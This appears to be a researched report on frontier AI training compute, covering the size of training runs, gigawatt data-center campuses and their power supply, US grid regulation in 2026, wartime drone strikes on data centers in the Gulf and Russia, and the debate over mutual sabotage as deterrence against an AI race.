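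Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. This prediction appears in 机器之心's Chinese account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The disclosure covers whole training runs, not just pre-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would each have needed less than 4% of New Carlisle for 90 days.

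However, "most" could still exclude the models that matter here. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, said that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic trained some of its smaller models partly on the output of a larger one. If that is right, the figure for a small model understates the compute needed to produce it, since the larger model had to be trained first. Both points are guesses, but the disclosure doesn't rule them out.

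Other developers may also need more compute than Anthropic for the same result, so Anthropic's training runs may be a poor guide to the size of theirs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data.

### What the rest of the compute does

Developers rent or own far more compute than these runs require. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and other infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, the range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs between $100 million and $210 million, or 1–2% of Anthropic's spending that quarter.

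Epoch AI estimated from press reports of documents shown to investors that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs for the models it released. Most of the R&D money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

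Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs and compared the results with OpenAI's:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
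| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. The table also measures spending, not computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

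The remaining 80–90% also includes some large jobs. Training a large model requires a large cluster even if the developer later decides not to release the model.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D took almost three-quarters of the spending in the 2024 figures. If final training runs still made up a tenth of R&D in 2025, they used about 5% of OpenAI's compute. Experiments and customer requests can run at many separate sites, so they better explain why a developer wants a lot of compute than why it wants that compute in one place.

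### Why reinforcement learning can spread out

Reinforcement learning further weakens the case for a single site because much of its computation is inference by copies of the model. The copies attempt tasks, and software or another model scores the attempts. A training cluster then uses the scores to adjust the parameters and sends the copies the new parameters.

The copies do not need to exchange data while they work. Ten thousand attempts of 50,000 tokens each come to about 2 gigabytes of text, a thousandth of what the two cities in the earlier example had to exchange at every step. The updated parameters take up 2 terabytes and need 16 seconds to send over the same line, but an attempt at a long task can last minutes or hours, and the copies can keep working with slightly outdated parameters while the new ones arrive. Only the cluster that adjusts the parameters has to meet the strict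 requirements of pre-training.

Reinforcement learning therefore needs many chips, but they don't all have to be in one place. Denain and Wu assumed that it achieves only 5–20% utilisation. At 10%, a developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning would need about 129,000 H100s for 90 days, four times as many as in the table above. It could place most of them at smaller sites.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model a great deal without a larger pre-training run. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models with almost the same pre-training loss. On an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests, GPT-4o scored 127, while o1 and o3, which gained their advantage through reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that needed one of the world's largest clusters, had a clearly better loss than any of them but scored 137, below both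 o1 and o3.

How much this changes the demand for large sites depends on how much of a training run is now reinforcement learning, which developers rarely disclose. Epoch AI assumed that, for OpenAI's first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the underlying model. The proportion has probably risen since. According to 机器之心, Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring the results.

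### What a flagship campus buys

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and much of its value comes from running experiments. Researchers would like to test ideas on small models, but many improvements have little effect until the training run is large. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a design that makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient makes a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. A company that tested the design only at the smaller size could easily discard it.

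Testing at the larger size takes a lot of compute. An experiment of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 41,000 H100s for a week. Colossus 2 could run 35 such experiments at once, while a site just big enough for a 10²⁶ run in 90 days could not finish one in that week. But a group of medium-sized sites could do the same work if each experiment fit within a single site. Google already uses many such sites.

A large site also makes each run faster. According to 机器之心's account of Anthropic's data, the company released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and also had new internal models in August, September and November. A developer working at this pace may not want to wait 90 days for a run. Finishing a 10²⁶ run in 30 days takes about 96,000 H100s, and finishing in ten days takes about 290,000, a fifth of Colossus 2. Many sites can do the 30-day run, but only about ten could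 do the ten-day run.

Developers cannot easily attempt a much larger pre-training run with smaller sites. The training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year from 2010, mainly because developers built larger clusters, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Developers still have reasons to make pre-training runs larger. In Anthropic's latest group of four models, the ones with larger pre-trained bases showed less misaligned behaviour in automated tests, although Kaplan regards that evidence as preliminary.

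Anthropic's next model may show whether developers are returning to larger runs. The company has postponed the model's pre-training by at least six weeks, and Nesov guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A 90-day run of that size would use 59% of New Carlisle's capacity or a third of Colossus 2's. If the largest runs then grew 4.5-fold a year while the largest campus grew 3.3-fold, the runs would outgrow any single campus in less than four years.

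## Why can so few places host a campus this large?

Few places can host a gigawatt campus because few can deliver that much electricity in the two years or less that it takes to build the data halls. The largest campuses are therefore where a utility has capacity to spare or where the company has installed its own gas turbines at a much higher price. Smaller sites are easier to connect, and the main reason companies still want a gigawatt in one place is probably that a large site spreads the fixed cost and delay of getting power over many more chips.

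### What a gigawatt site needs

A campus with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.2 to 1.4 GW of facility power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), 100 MW can power about 80,000 American households, so the campus needs about as much electricity as a million homes.

| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Halls, from clearing the land to first operation | Under two years |
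| Grid study and connection agreement | A few months to more than a year |
| Large power transformers | About two and a half years |
| On-site gas plant with small turbines or engines | Under two years |
| Large gas plant built by a utility | Four years or more |
| Long high-voltage transmission line | Often five to ten years |

Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. It measures from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction, so its build times leave out any earlier search for a site or negotiation over power. It also counts a campus as operational when the first part goes live, and the campus may reach a gigawatt much later.

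Transformers, which lower the voltage of long-distance lines to a level the campus can use, had an average wait of 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Large gas turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of three main manufacturers, said in December 2025 that its orders and reservations stretched into 2029. A company that runs its own turbines also normally needs an air-quality permit.

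Land is easier to find than power. The New Carlisle campus occupies about 1,200 acres of former farmland, and rural America has plenty of plots that size, but far fewer of them lie next to a high-capacity transmission line or a large gas pipeline.

A lack of water can rule out a location, but companies can design campuses to use less. The Congressional Research Service cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100 MW data center consumes about 2 million litres a day, 725,000 of them on site. At that rate, a gigawatt campus would use about 7 million litres a day on site. Many new AI campuses use much less because they circulate the same coolant in a closed loop. Microsoft says the first fill at Fairwater Atlanta took as much water as 20 homes use in a year.

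Fibre is a smaller obstacle. A remote campus may need new cable routes, but the largest companies already lay a great deal of cable. Microsoft, for example, reported adding 120,000 miles of fibre in the United States in one year.

Money limits who can build a campus this large more than where they can build it. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center at $50–60 billion, most of it for the equipment inside. Only a few companies can spend or borrow that much for one site.

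### How a utility handles a request for a gigawatt

The developer first tells the local utility where the campus will be, how much power it needs and how quickly its demand will rise. The utility then has to find out whether the project will really be built there, because developers often submit the same project to several utilities and build only where they get the first answer. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, partly to filter out such requests. For sites above 75 MW, it requires proof that the developer owns, leases or otherwise controls the land, a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclosure of similar requests elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

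Engineers then carry out a load study. They add the campus to a computer model of the grid, usually at full demand on a day when the grid is under strain, and remove one line or power plant at a time to see whether anything else overloads. The study produces a list of the lines, substations and other equipment that the utility must add, with a cost and a date for each. The utility also checks whether its power plants can meet the extra demand, since a campus may have a good connection to a grid that is short of generation, or a poor connection to a grid that has enough.

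The campus then needs a contract with the utility. Some utilities have a tariff, a published set of terms for every customer of a certain size. Others negotiate a special contract, much of which is usually confidential. Either way, a state utility commission normally has to approve the terms, along with any power plant the utility wants to build and charge to its customers. Consumer groups and other large users can object at this stage. Construction follows, and the utility typically switches on the supply in stages as the halls fill.

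Minimum payments are the most important protection in these contracts. AEP Ohio, the utility for the Columbus area, has had a tariff for new data centers above 25 MW since July 2025. Customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

Suppose a campus reserves 1,000 MW but uses only 600 MW, and the utility charges $10 per kilowatt a month. The customer would pay $6 million a month for the power it used, but the 85% rule bills it for at least 850 MW, which raises the payment to $8.5 million a month, or at least $816 million over the eight years after the build-up. The rule also discourages speculative requests. AEP Ohio said its queue of data center projects fell from 30 GW to 13 GW once developers had to accept such terms.

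Even a long contract may end before the equipment wears out. Meta's contract for Hyperion runs for 15 years, while a new gas plant can operate for 30 years or more. The utility, Entergy Louisiana, is building three plants for $3.2 billion. If it recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, it will have $1.6 billion left to recover when the contract ends. Meta may renew, or other customers may need the power by then. If neither happens, the utility's other customers could have to pay for plants they don't need.

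In March 2026, seven technology companies promised to avoid this kind of cost shifting. Under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, they would supply or buy the new power generation they need and pay for grid upgrades. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley pointed out in a letter that officials could not verify this without better data (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

### How the flagship campuses get their power

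The next table covers today's five largest campuses, plus Hyperion and one Google site. The size listed is the output of a campus's dedicated gas plants or, if it has none, the campus's IT power. The cost column covers only dedicated plants whose builder has given a figure.

| Campus | Type of supply | Size | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Gas plants built by Entergy Louisiana | 2,262 MW | $3.2 billion | Approved August 2025, first plants due late 2028 |
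| Prometheus | On-site gas plants built by Williams, plus grid | 400 MW | $1.6 billion | Due in full by end of November 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI's own gas turbines nearby, plus other supplies | 1,200 MW | – | Permit March 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | Grid plus on-site gas | 360 MW | – | First halls opened September 2025 |
| New Carlisle | Grid, Indiana Michigan Power | 1,037 MW | – | New terms for large loads February 2025 |
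| Fairwater Atlanta | Grid, Georgia Power | 636 MW | – | New terms for large loads January 2025 |
| New Albany (Google) | Grid, AEP Ohio | 339 MW | – | New data center tariff July 2025 |

The gas plants for Hyperion and Prometheus show how much companies will pay to save time. The Hyperion plants cost about $1,400 per kilowatt and the Prometheus plants $4,000. Part of the difference probably pays for spare machines, since an on-site plant can't rely on a utility's other plants when a unit breaks down. But the Prometheus plants were also planned to be ready sooner. Entergy, the utility building the Hyperion plants, applied for permission in late 2024 and expects the first ones to run four years later, in late 2028. Williams, a gas pipeline company, announced the Prometheus plants in March 2025 and planned to have them in full operation 20 months later.

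The extra cost of faster plants is small compared with what AI compute earns. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month to rent 110,000 GPUs. If those GPUs need as much power as the first block of chips at Colossus 2, they draw at most 335 MW. Supplying that power from plants like those at Prometheus would cost about $870 million more than from plants like Hyperion's, a difference of less than one month's rent. Most of the rent has to cover the chips and the building, but even if only a tenth were profit, the faster plants would recover their extra construction cost in under ten months. They would also be ready more than two years earlier. On-site plants may burn more gas for the same output, which would lengthen the payback somewhat.

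Companies save time partly by using smaller turbines. The permit for Colossus 2 covers 41 turbines with an average output of 29 MW, whereas each of the three Hyperion plants produces about 750 MW. Smaller turbines are generally less efficient, but they are quicker to buy, and a company can start using each one as it arrives. Colossus 2 would still need other power at its peak. At Epoch AI's default ratio, its 1,246 MW of IT power corresponds to a peak of about 1,740 MW for the whole facility, well above the 1,200 MW in the permit.

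Each campus in these deals either uses an existing grid or adds gas, and none waited for a new nuclear plant. Several combine power that is available soon with power that arrives later. Meta built halls at Hyperion long before the power plants were due, which makes sense when a few months of lost computing cost more than an idle building. The customer also takes on a large share of the financial risk, by making minimum payments to a utility or paying for its own turbines.

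### Federal and state rules in 2026

In the United States, states regulate local utilities and retail sales of electricity, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. Large data centers involve both state and federal regulation. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to write rules for connecting them to the grid faster, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

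FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction. Each had 60 days to justify its existing rules or propose new ones, and 30 days to explain how it would secure enough generation. The orders themselves did not change any grid operator's rules, as Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains.

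The order to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, gives the clearest idea of what FERC wants. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), FERC suggested:

- defining a large load as a new site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts
- finishing each study within 60 to 90 days
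- charging a non-refundable application fee and requiring larger commitments as a project advances
- making the customer cover the cost of grid upgrades and post security, even if it later uses less power than planned or never opens

FERC also wants a faster route for campuses that put less strain on the grid. A campus that agrees to cut its consumption at busy times may not need every upgrade, so it could connect sooner. A new power plant could also get a simpler study if it serves a campus at the same site or up to about two substations away and matches its output to the campus's demand. For a campus with its own generation, this simpler study could matter more than a faster ordinary one.

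FERC rejected most of PJM's own plan on October 9. PJM wanted data centers to bring new generating capacity with them or let the grid operator cut their supply when power was short. FERC said this intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

The regional operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM proposes to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for a load study, but the combined review would also cover generation. If it works, it could prevent cases where a campus has approval to connect but the power plant it depends on is still in a separate queue.

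These orders apply to only two of the five largest campuses, New Carlisle and Prometheus, both in PJM's region. Fairwater Atlanta and Colossus 2 are in parts of the South with no regional operator like PJM, and the fifth is in Texas, which runs a largely separate grid.

### Texas pauses its approvals

Texas shows how many companies want to build sites this large. In August 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was tracking more than 1,800 requests from large users. The requests totaled 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). About 90% were for data centers. The queue had grown by 36 GW since mid-June, when Utility Dive reported a total of 438 GW.

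ERCOT used to study each connection request separately. In June, Texas's Public Utility Commission approved a process for studying them in batches, starting with Batch Zero. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals of new data center connections until the state had audited the projects. The audit covers the 250 to 300 projects eligible for Batch Zero, which have a combined demand of 200 GW (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The average project is therefore 670 to 800 MW, about the size of Fairwater Atlanta or Stargate Abilene.

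ERCOT had already planned spot checks on these projects, so the order mostly brought them forward and added requirements. But the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, a small fraction of what a gigawatt campus costs to build. ERCOT aimed to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). State environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits by mid-November (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

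Meanwhile, Texas weakened its planned financial filter. *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026) reports that regulators reduced the non-refundable fees for Batch Zero in June. In September the commission adopted its permanent standards under Senate Bill 6. It dropped a non-refundable connection fee that was in the March draft and gave projects more time to start drawing power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). Both changes help serious developers, but they also help speculative ones, which can lengthen the queue and slow everyone down.

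### Is power really the limit?

Electricity clearly limits some campuses. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 30% of the compute at Prometheus depended on its gas plants reaching full operation. At Hyperion, finished halls may go without power for about two years.

According to the Warren and Hawley letter, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, judged in January 2026 that ten of the country's 16 electric grids were at elevated or high risk of shortfalls.

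The length of the queues is weaker evidence. Cobler (2026), in *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, reported that ERCOT's forecast implied Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years, and that ERCOT said the forecast was wrong because so many data centers had applied prematurely. AEP Ohio's queue shrank by more than half when developers had to commit money. Neither grid needs to supply every project in its queue, but both have to work out which projects are real.

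Power does not seem to have been a hard limit for the industry as a whole so far. The largest sites have kept growing quickly, and companies still finish the first halls in under two years. But projects that never found a power supply are not among the largest campuses, so the build times of those campuses are weak evidence of how hard it would be to build one at a typical location.

Growth in global compute is better evidence because it includes sites of every size. Operating compute grew by about 23 million H100e in the first eleven months of 2026. At 1,200 H100e per megawatt, the extra chips need about 19 GW of IT power. The five largest campuses have only 4.4 GW, including what they had before 2026, so at least three-quarters of the new capacity must be elsewhere.

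That calculation assumes that companies could plug in their new chips on time. If many chips were waiting in warehouses for electricity, the calculation would overstate the growth. CoreWeave's installation times fell during 2025, which is evidence against a widespread delay, but this is only one company.

Epoch AI's December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* made a broader case against the power limit. It argued that the United States could probably meet AI's demand with gas, solar power and flexible use of the existing grid, and that developers would pay the extra cost because power is a small part of their spending. The prices at Prometheus support the point about cost. At $4,000 per kilowatt, a gigawatt of on-site generation costs $4 billion, less than a tenth of Huang's estimate for the whole data center. The argument's main weakness is that higher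 spending cannot immediately increase the supply of turbines and transformers, so a company that pays more may only take a turbine that another company would have bought.

Finance has not stopped the growth either. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Two months earlier, it had found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. The companies can keep building for now, but more of the money has to come from their savings or from lenders and investors, who may become less willing to provide it if AI revenue disappoints.

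The evidence better fits a limit on where and how fast developers can build than a limit on total growth. A developer that insists on a particular place and cheap utility power may wait four years, while one that will consider several states and use expensive gas can often start within two.

### Scarce sites or economies of scale?

A shortage of suitable sites alone cannot explain the concentration. If power were the only concern, a developer that struggled to get 1 GW in one place could ask for 100 MW in each of ten places, and each request would be less likely to need a new power plant or a long transmission line. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, already does something similar.

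Developers keep choosing large sites because many of the costs of a campus do not grow in proportion to its size. A request for 1 GW of power needs more engineering than one for 100 MW, but it doesn't need ten times as many contracts, hearings or negotiations with landowners. One high-voltage line can serve many data halls. Construction crews can repeat the same design without moving to another state, and spare parts and technicians can stay in one place. The developer can also finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in weeks at such a site, even if it rarely needs to.

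These savings help explain why existing campuses keep growing. Three of the five projects due to set records in 2027 and 2028 are expansions or later phases of campuses that already operate in part. The owner already has land, a grid connection, workers and a relationship with the utility. The existing connection becomes more valuable as power gets harder to obtain at new sites.

The Texas queue is also evidence that economies of scale explain the size of the campuses better than scarce power does. Developers have proposed hundreds of sites there, and the average project in the first batch is nearly as large as today's flagships. Many of these sites will never open, but the proposals suggest that companies would build more campuses of this size if they could get the power. Scarce power therefore explains why there are still so few. Faster connections would probably produce more gigawatt campuses,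 each with a smaller share of the world's compute.

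## Could war or sabotage put a campus out of action?

War put several large data centers out of action in 2026, but none of them was a frontier training campus. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf, and Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers run by Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. Both companies permanently lost some customer data, and some repairs will probably run into 2027. An attack on a campus deep inside the United States is much less likely, mainly because it would risk war with a nuclear power, but an American campus is just as hard to hide, move or replace.

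### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. Each zone has its own power and network connections, so a fire or power cut should affect only one zone. A customer that keeps copies of its data in two zones can keep operating if one fails.

In early March, Iran began firing at Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for the US-Israeli campaign against it. Drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. According to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), a second zone in AWS's Bahrain region failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

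On September 15, AWS acknowledged that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. It promised the next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least eight months. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

AWS said that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy was designed to withstand. Separate zones work well against accidents. If two zones are each disabled once in a hundred years by unrelated accidents, both will fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. That calculation doesn't hold in a war, because an enemy with a reason to attack one zone usually has the same reason to attack the other.

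### Yandex's data centers in Russia

Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers in Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. They then hit a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte, the Associated Press reported in *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (Fortune, 2026). Kyiv called the strikes retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. The outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford.

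Yandex had rehearsed losing one data center, but lost three in four days. The table shows its recovery, based on company statements in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026), Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) and Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). The last row is an industry estimate from The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

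| By | Days since first strike | State of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| October 29 | 21 | Key functions of all services working |
| November 10 | 33 | 97.16% of cloud customers' data accessible, the other 2.84% lost |
| December 2 | 55 | 99.99% of files on Yandex Disk, a file storage service, accessible |
| About April 2027 | About 180 | Replacement equipment delivered |

Yandex restored services long before it could restore the equipment, presumably by moving work to its surviving sites. The lost 2.84% of data may amount to about 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reported that the company also withdrew its financial forecast for the year.

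What happened to Yandex's three AI supercomputers, two of which were at Sasovo, matters more for frontier training. A week after the first strike, computing specialists thought that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three and that replacing their Nvidia chips could take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). On October 26, however, Yandex said that none was damaged and that it had moved all three to new sites (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)).

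Yandex said its supercomputers survived the Ukrainian strikes, but they were not yet running again, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). A company under attack has reasons to play down its losses. If the claim is true, the strikes put Russia's best-known AI machines out of use for weeks but did not destroy them.

Frontier developers could not relocate their hardware as Yandex did. In 2021 Yandex's three supercomputers had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total, roughly 1,200 H100e, or less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. Yandex could find room and power for that many chips elsewhere in Russia within about two weeks. A developer moving a gigawatt of hardware would need a site with another gigawatt of power and cooling, and few places have that much to spare.

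### Threats against Stargate UAE

Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, which is under construction in Abu Dhabi. It is the 1 GW first phase of a planned 5 GW AI campus led by G42, an Emirati AI company. The phase will cost $30 billion, and its first 200 MW were due in 2026.

In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared that facilities in the region linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets, according to iFeng's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April, the Iranian armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. There are no reports of damage to the site.

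The threats seem to have changed the UAE's plans for its AI data center. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE had planned a single campus of ten square miles. Officials now expect to keep the first phase where it is, with better protection, and spread the rest over several sites. They are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling, and they want interceptors and jamming equipment to defend against drones and missiles. Facilities for military data could be built inside mountains.

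All six sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect its cost and timing. G42 said construction was on schedule and that it continuously reviewed the details for security. This is consistent with the report, since the sources also expected the first phase to go ahead.

### Why a campus is hard to defend

Connor Martin, a national security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (October 2026) that data centers are vulnerable to attack because they are large, their locations are fixed and their systems depend on each other. An average data center covers about 100,000 square feet, a little over two acres. The New Carlisle campus occupies about 1,200 acres, and the original plan for the UAE campus would have covered 6,400.

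A site that large is also difficult to conceal, and its owner can't move it when a threat appears. Martin contrasts such sites with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October. Damage can also spread beyond the point of impact, because chips are useless without power, cooling and a network. In the Gulf, some of the damage came from the water used to put out the fires.

Rebuilding a damaged campus is slow because the owner has to wait for equipment just as the builder of a new campus does. Already having the land and the grid connection saves time, but some heavy electrical equipment takes more than two years to arrive, and the owner would have to compete with other companies for replacement chips.

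Spreading compute across many sites limits what one attack can destroy, but makes the sites more expensive to protect. Ten 100 MW sites need ten sets of sensors, guards and interceptors, while a 1 GW campus needs one larger set. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia has too little air defence for such a big country. A country in that position would find five campuses easier to cover than fifty.

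### How much of this applies inside the United States?

The evidence from the Gulf and Russia is of little help in estimating how likely an attack on an American campus is. Iran and Ukraine attacked targets within range of their drones, but the five largest campuses are thousands of miles from any hostile state. A foreign government that openly attacked one would have to expect a military response from the United States, whereas Iran and Ukraine had much less to lose because they were already at war.

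Distance doesn't remove the danger entirely. American agencies agreed in November 2026 on how to counter unauthorised drones after a surge in flights over sensitive sites (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). But most unauthorised flights are not attacks, and the agreement was not specifically about data centers.

The cases are more useful as evidence of what happens after an attack succeeds. Three patterns would probably hold in the United States: services can return long before the equipment does, backups prevent most data loss, and several sites can fail at once if one enemy targets them all. It is less clear how much AI hardware would survive, because the Gulf facilities served general cloud customers and the Yandex machines were tiny by frontier standards.

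The most valuable data at a training campus is the model, which is easy to copy. A full saved state of a trillion-parameter training run takes up only about 16 terabytes, while Yandex may have lost 6,000 times as much data. A developer that regularly saves its runs to another site could lose a whole campus and still have its models, although it would have to protect each extra copy from theft. It could not restore the lost computing capacity from a backup, so it would have to fit the work into its other sites, rent more capacity or wait.

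### Could mutual sabotage deter a race?

Some strategists think that the vulnerability of AI projects could make the world safer. The best-known case for this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state is close to building an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project. If the state loses control of the AI, its rivals are in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them.

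If every major power expects its rivals to sabotage an attempt at an AI monopoly, none can gain much by racing for one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state could begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes on data centers or wider hostilities. They think the earlier steps would probably make physical strikes unnecessary. They also want governments to build data centers far from cities, so that any strike would kill fewer people.

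MAIM is only loosely comparable to Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike first, at a project that had not yet harmed anyone. The state would therefore need to know a lot about what its rival is doing.

Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state that notices a breakthrough too late cannot stop it, and one that misreads an ordinary project may start a needless conflict. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work with imperfect information, and that spies can learn a lot about AI companies. Their reply seems right for a project that fills a flagship campus for months, but it is less convincing for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which many ordinary sites could host.

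It is also hard to say which projects would justify an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI systems that do AI research themselves and so improve their successors with little human help. This is a more useful threshold than "superintelligence", which nobody can measure in advance. But companies automate research gradually, and two governments could disagree about when a rival had crossed the threshold.

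Critics also doubt that the threat is credible. A government may not believe that its rival would risk a war over a computing project, and then the threat will not deter it. If it does believe the threat, it may hide its work or hurry to finish. Proponents answer that states have options well short of an airstrike, and that an unrestrained race would be more dangerous. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but it is a poor warning because the victim may mistake it for a technical fault.

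Even a successful attack might only delay the project. Destroying all five of the largest campuses would probably leave at least two-thirds of the frontier developers' compute intact. The researchers would still know what they had learned and probably have copies of their models. A state could attack again, but each attack would make the next one harder to keep secret and more likely to bring retaliation.

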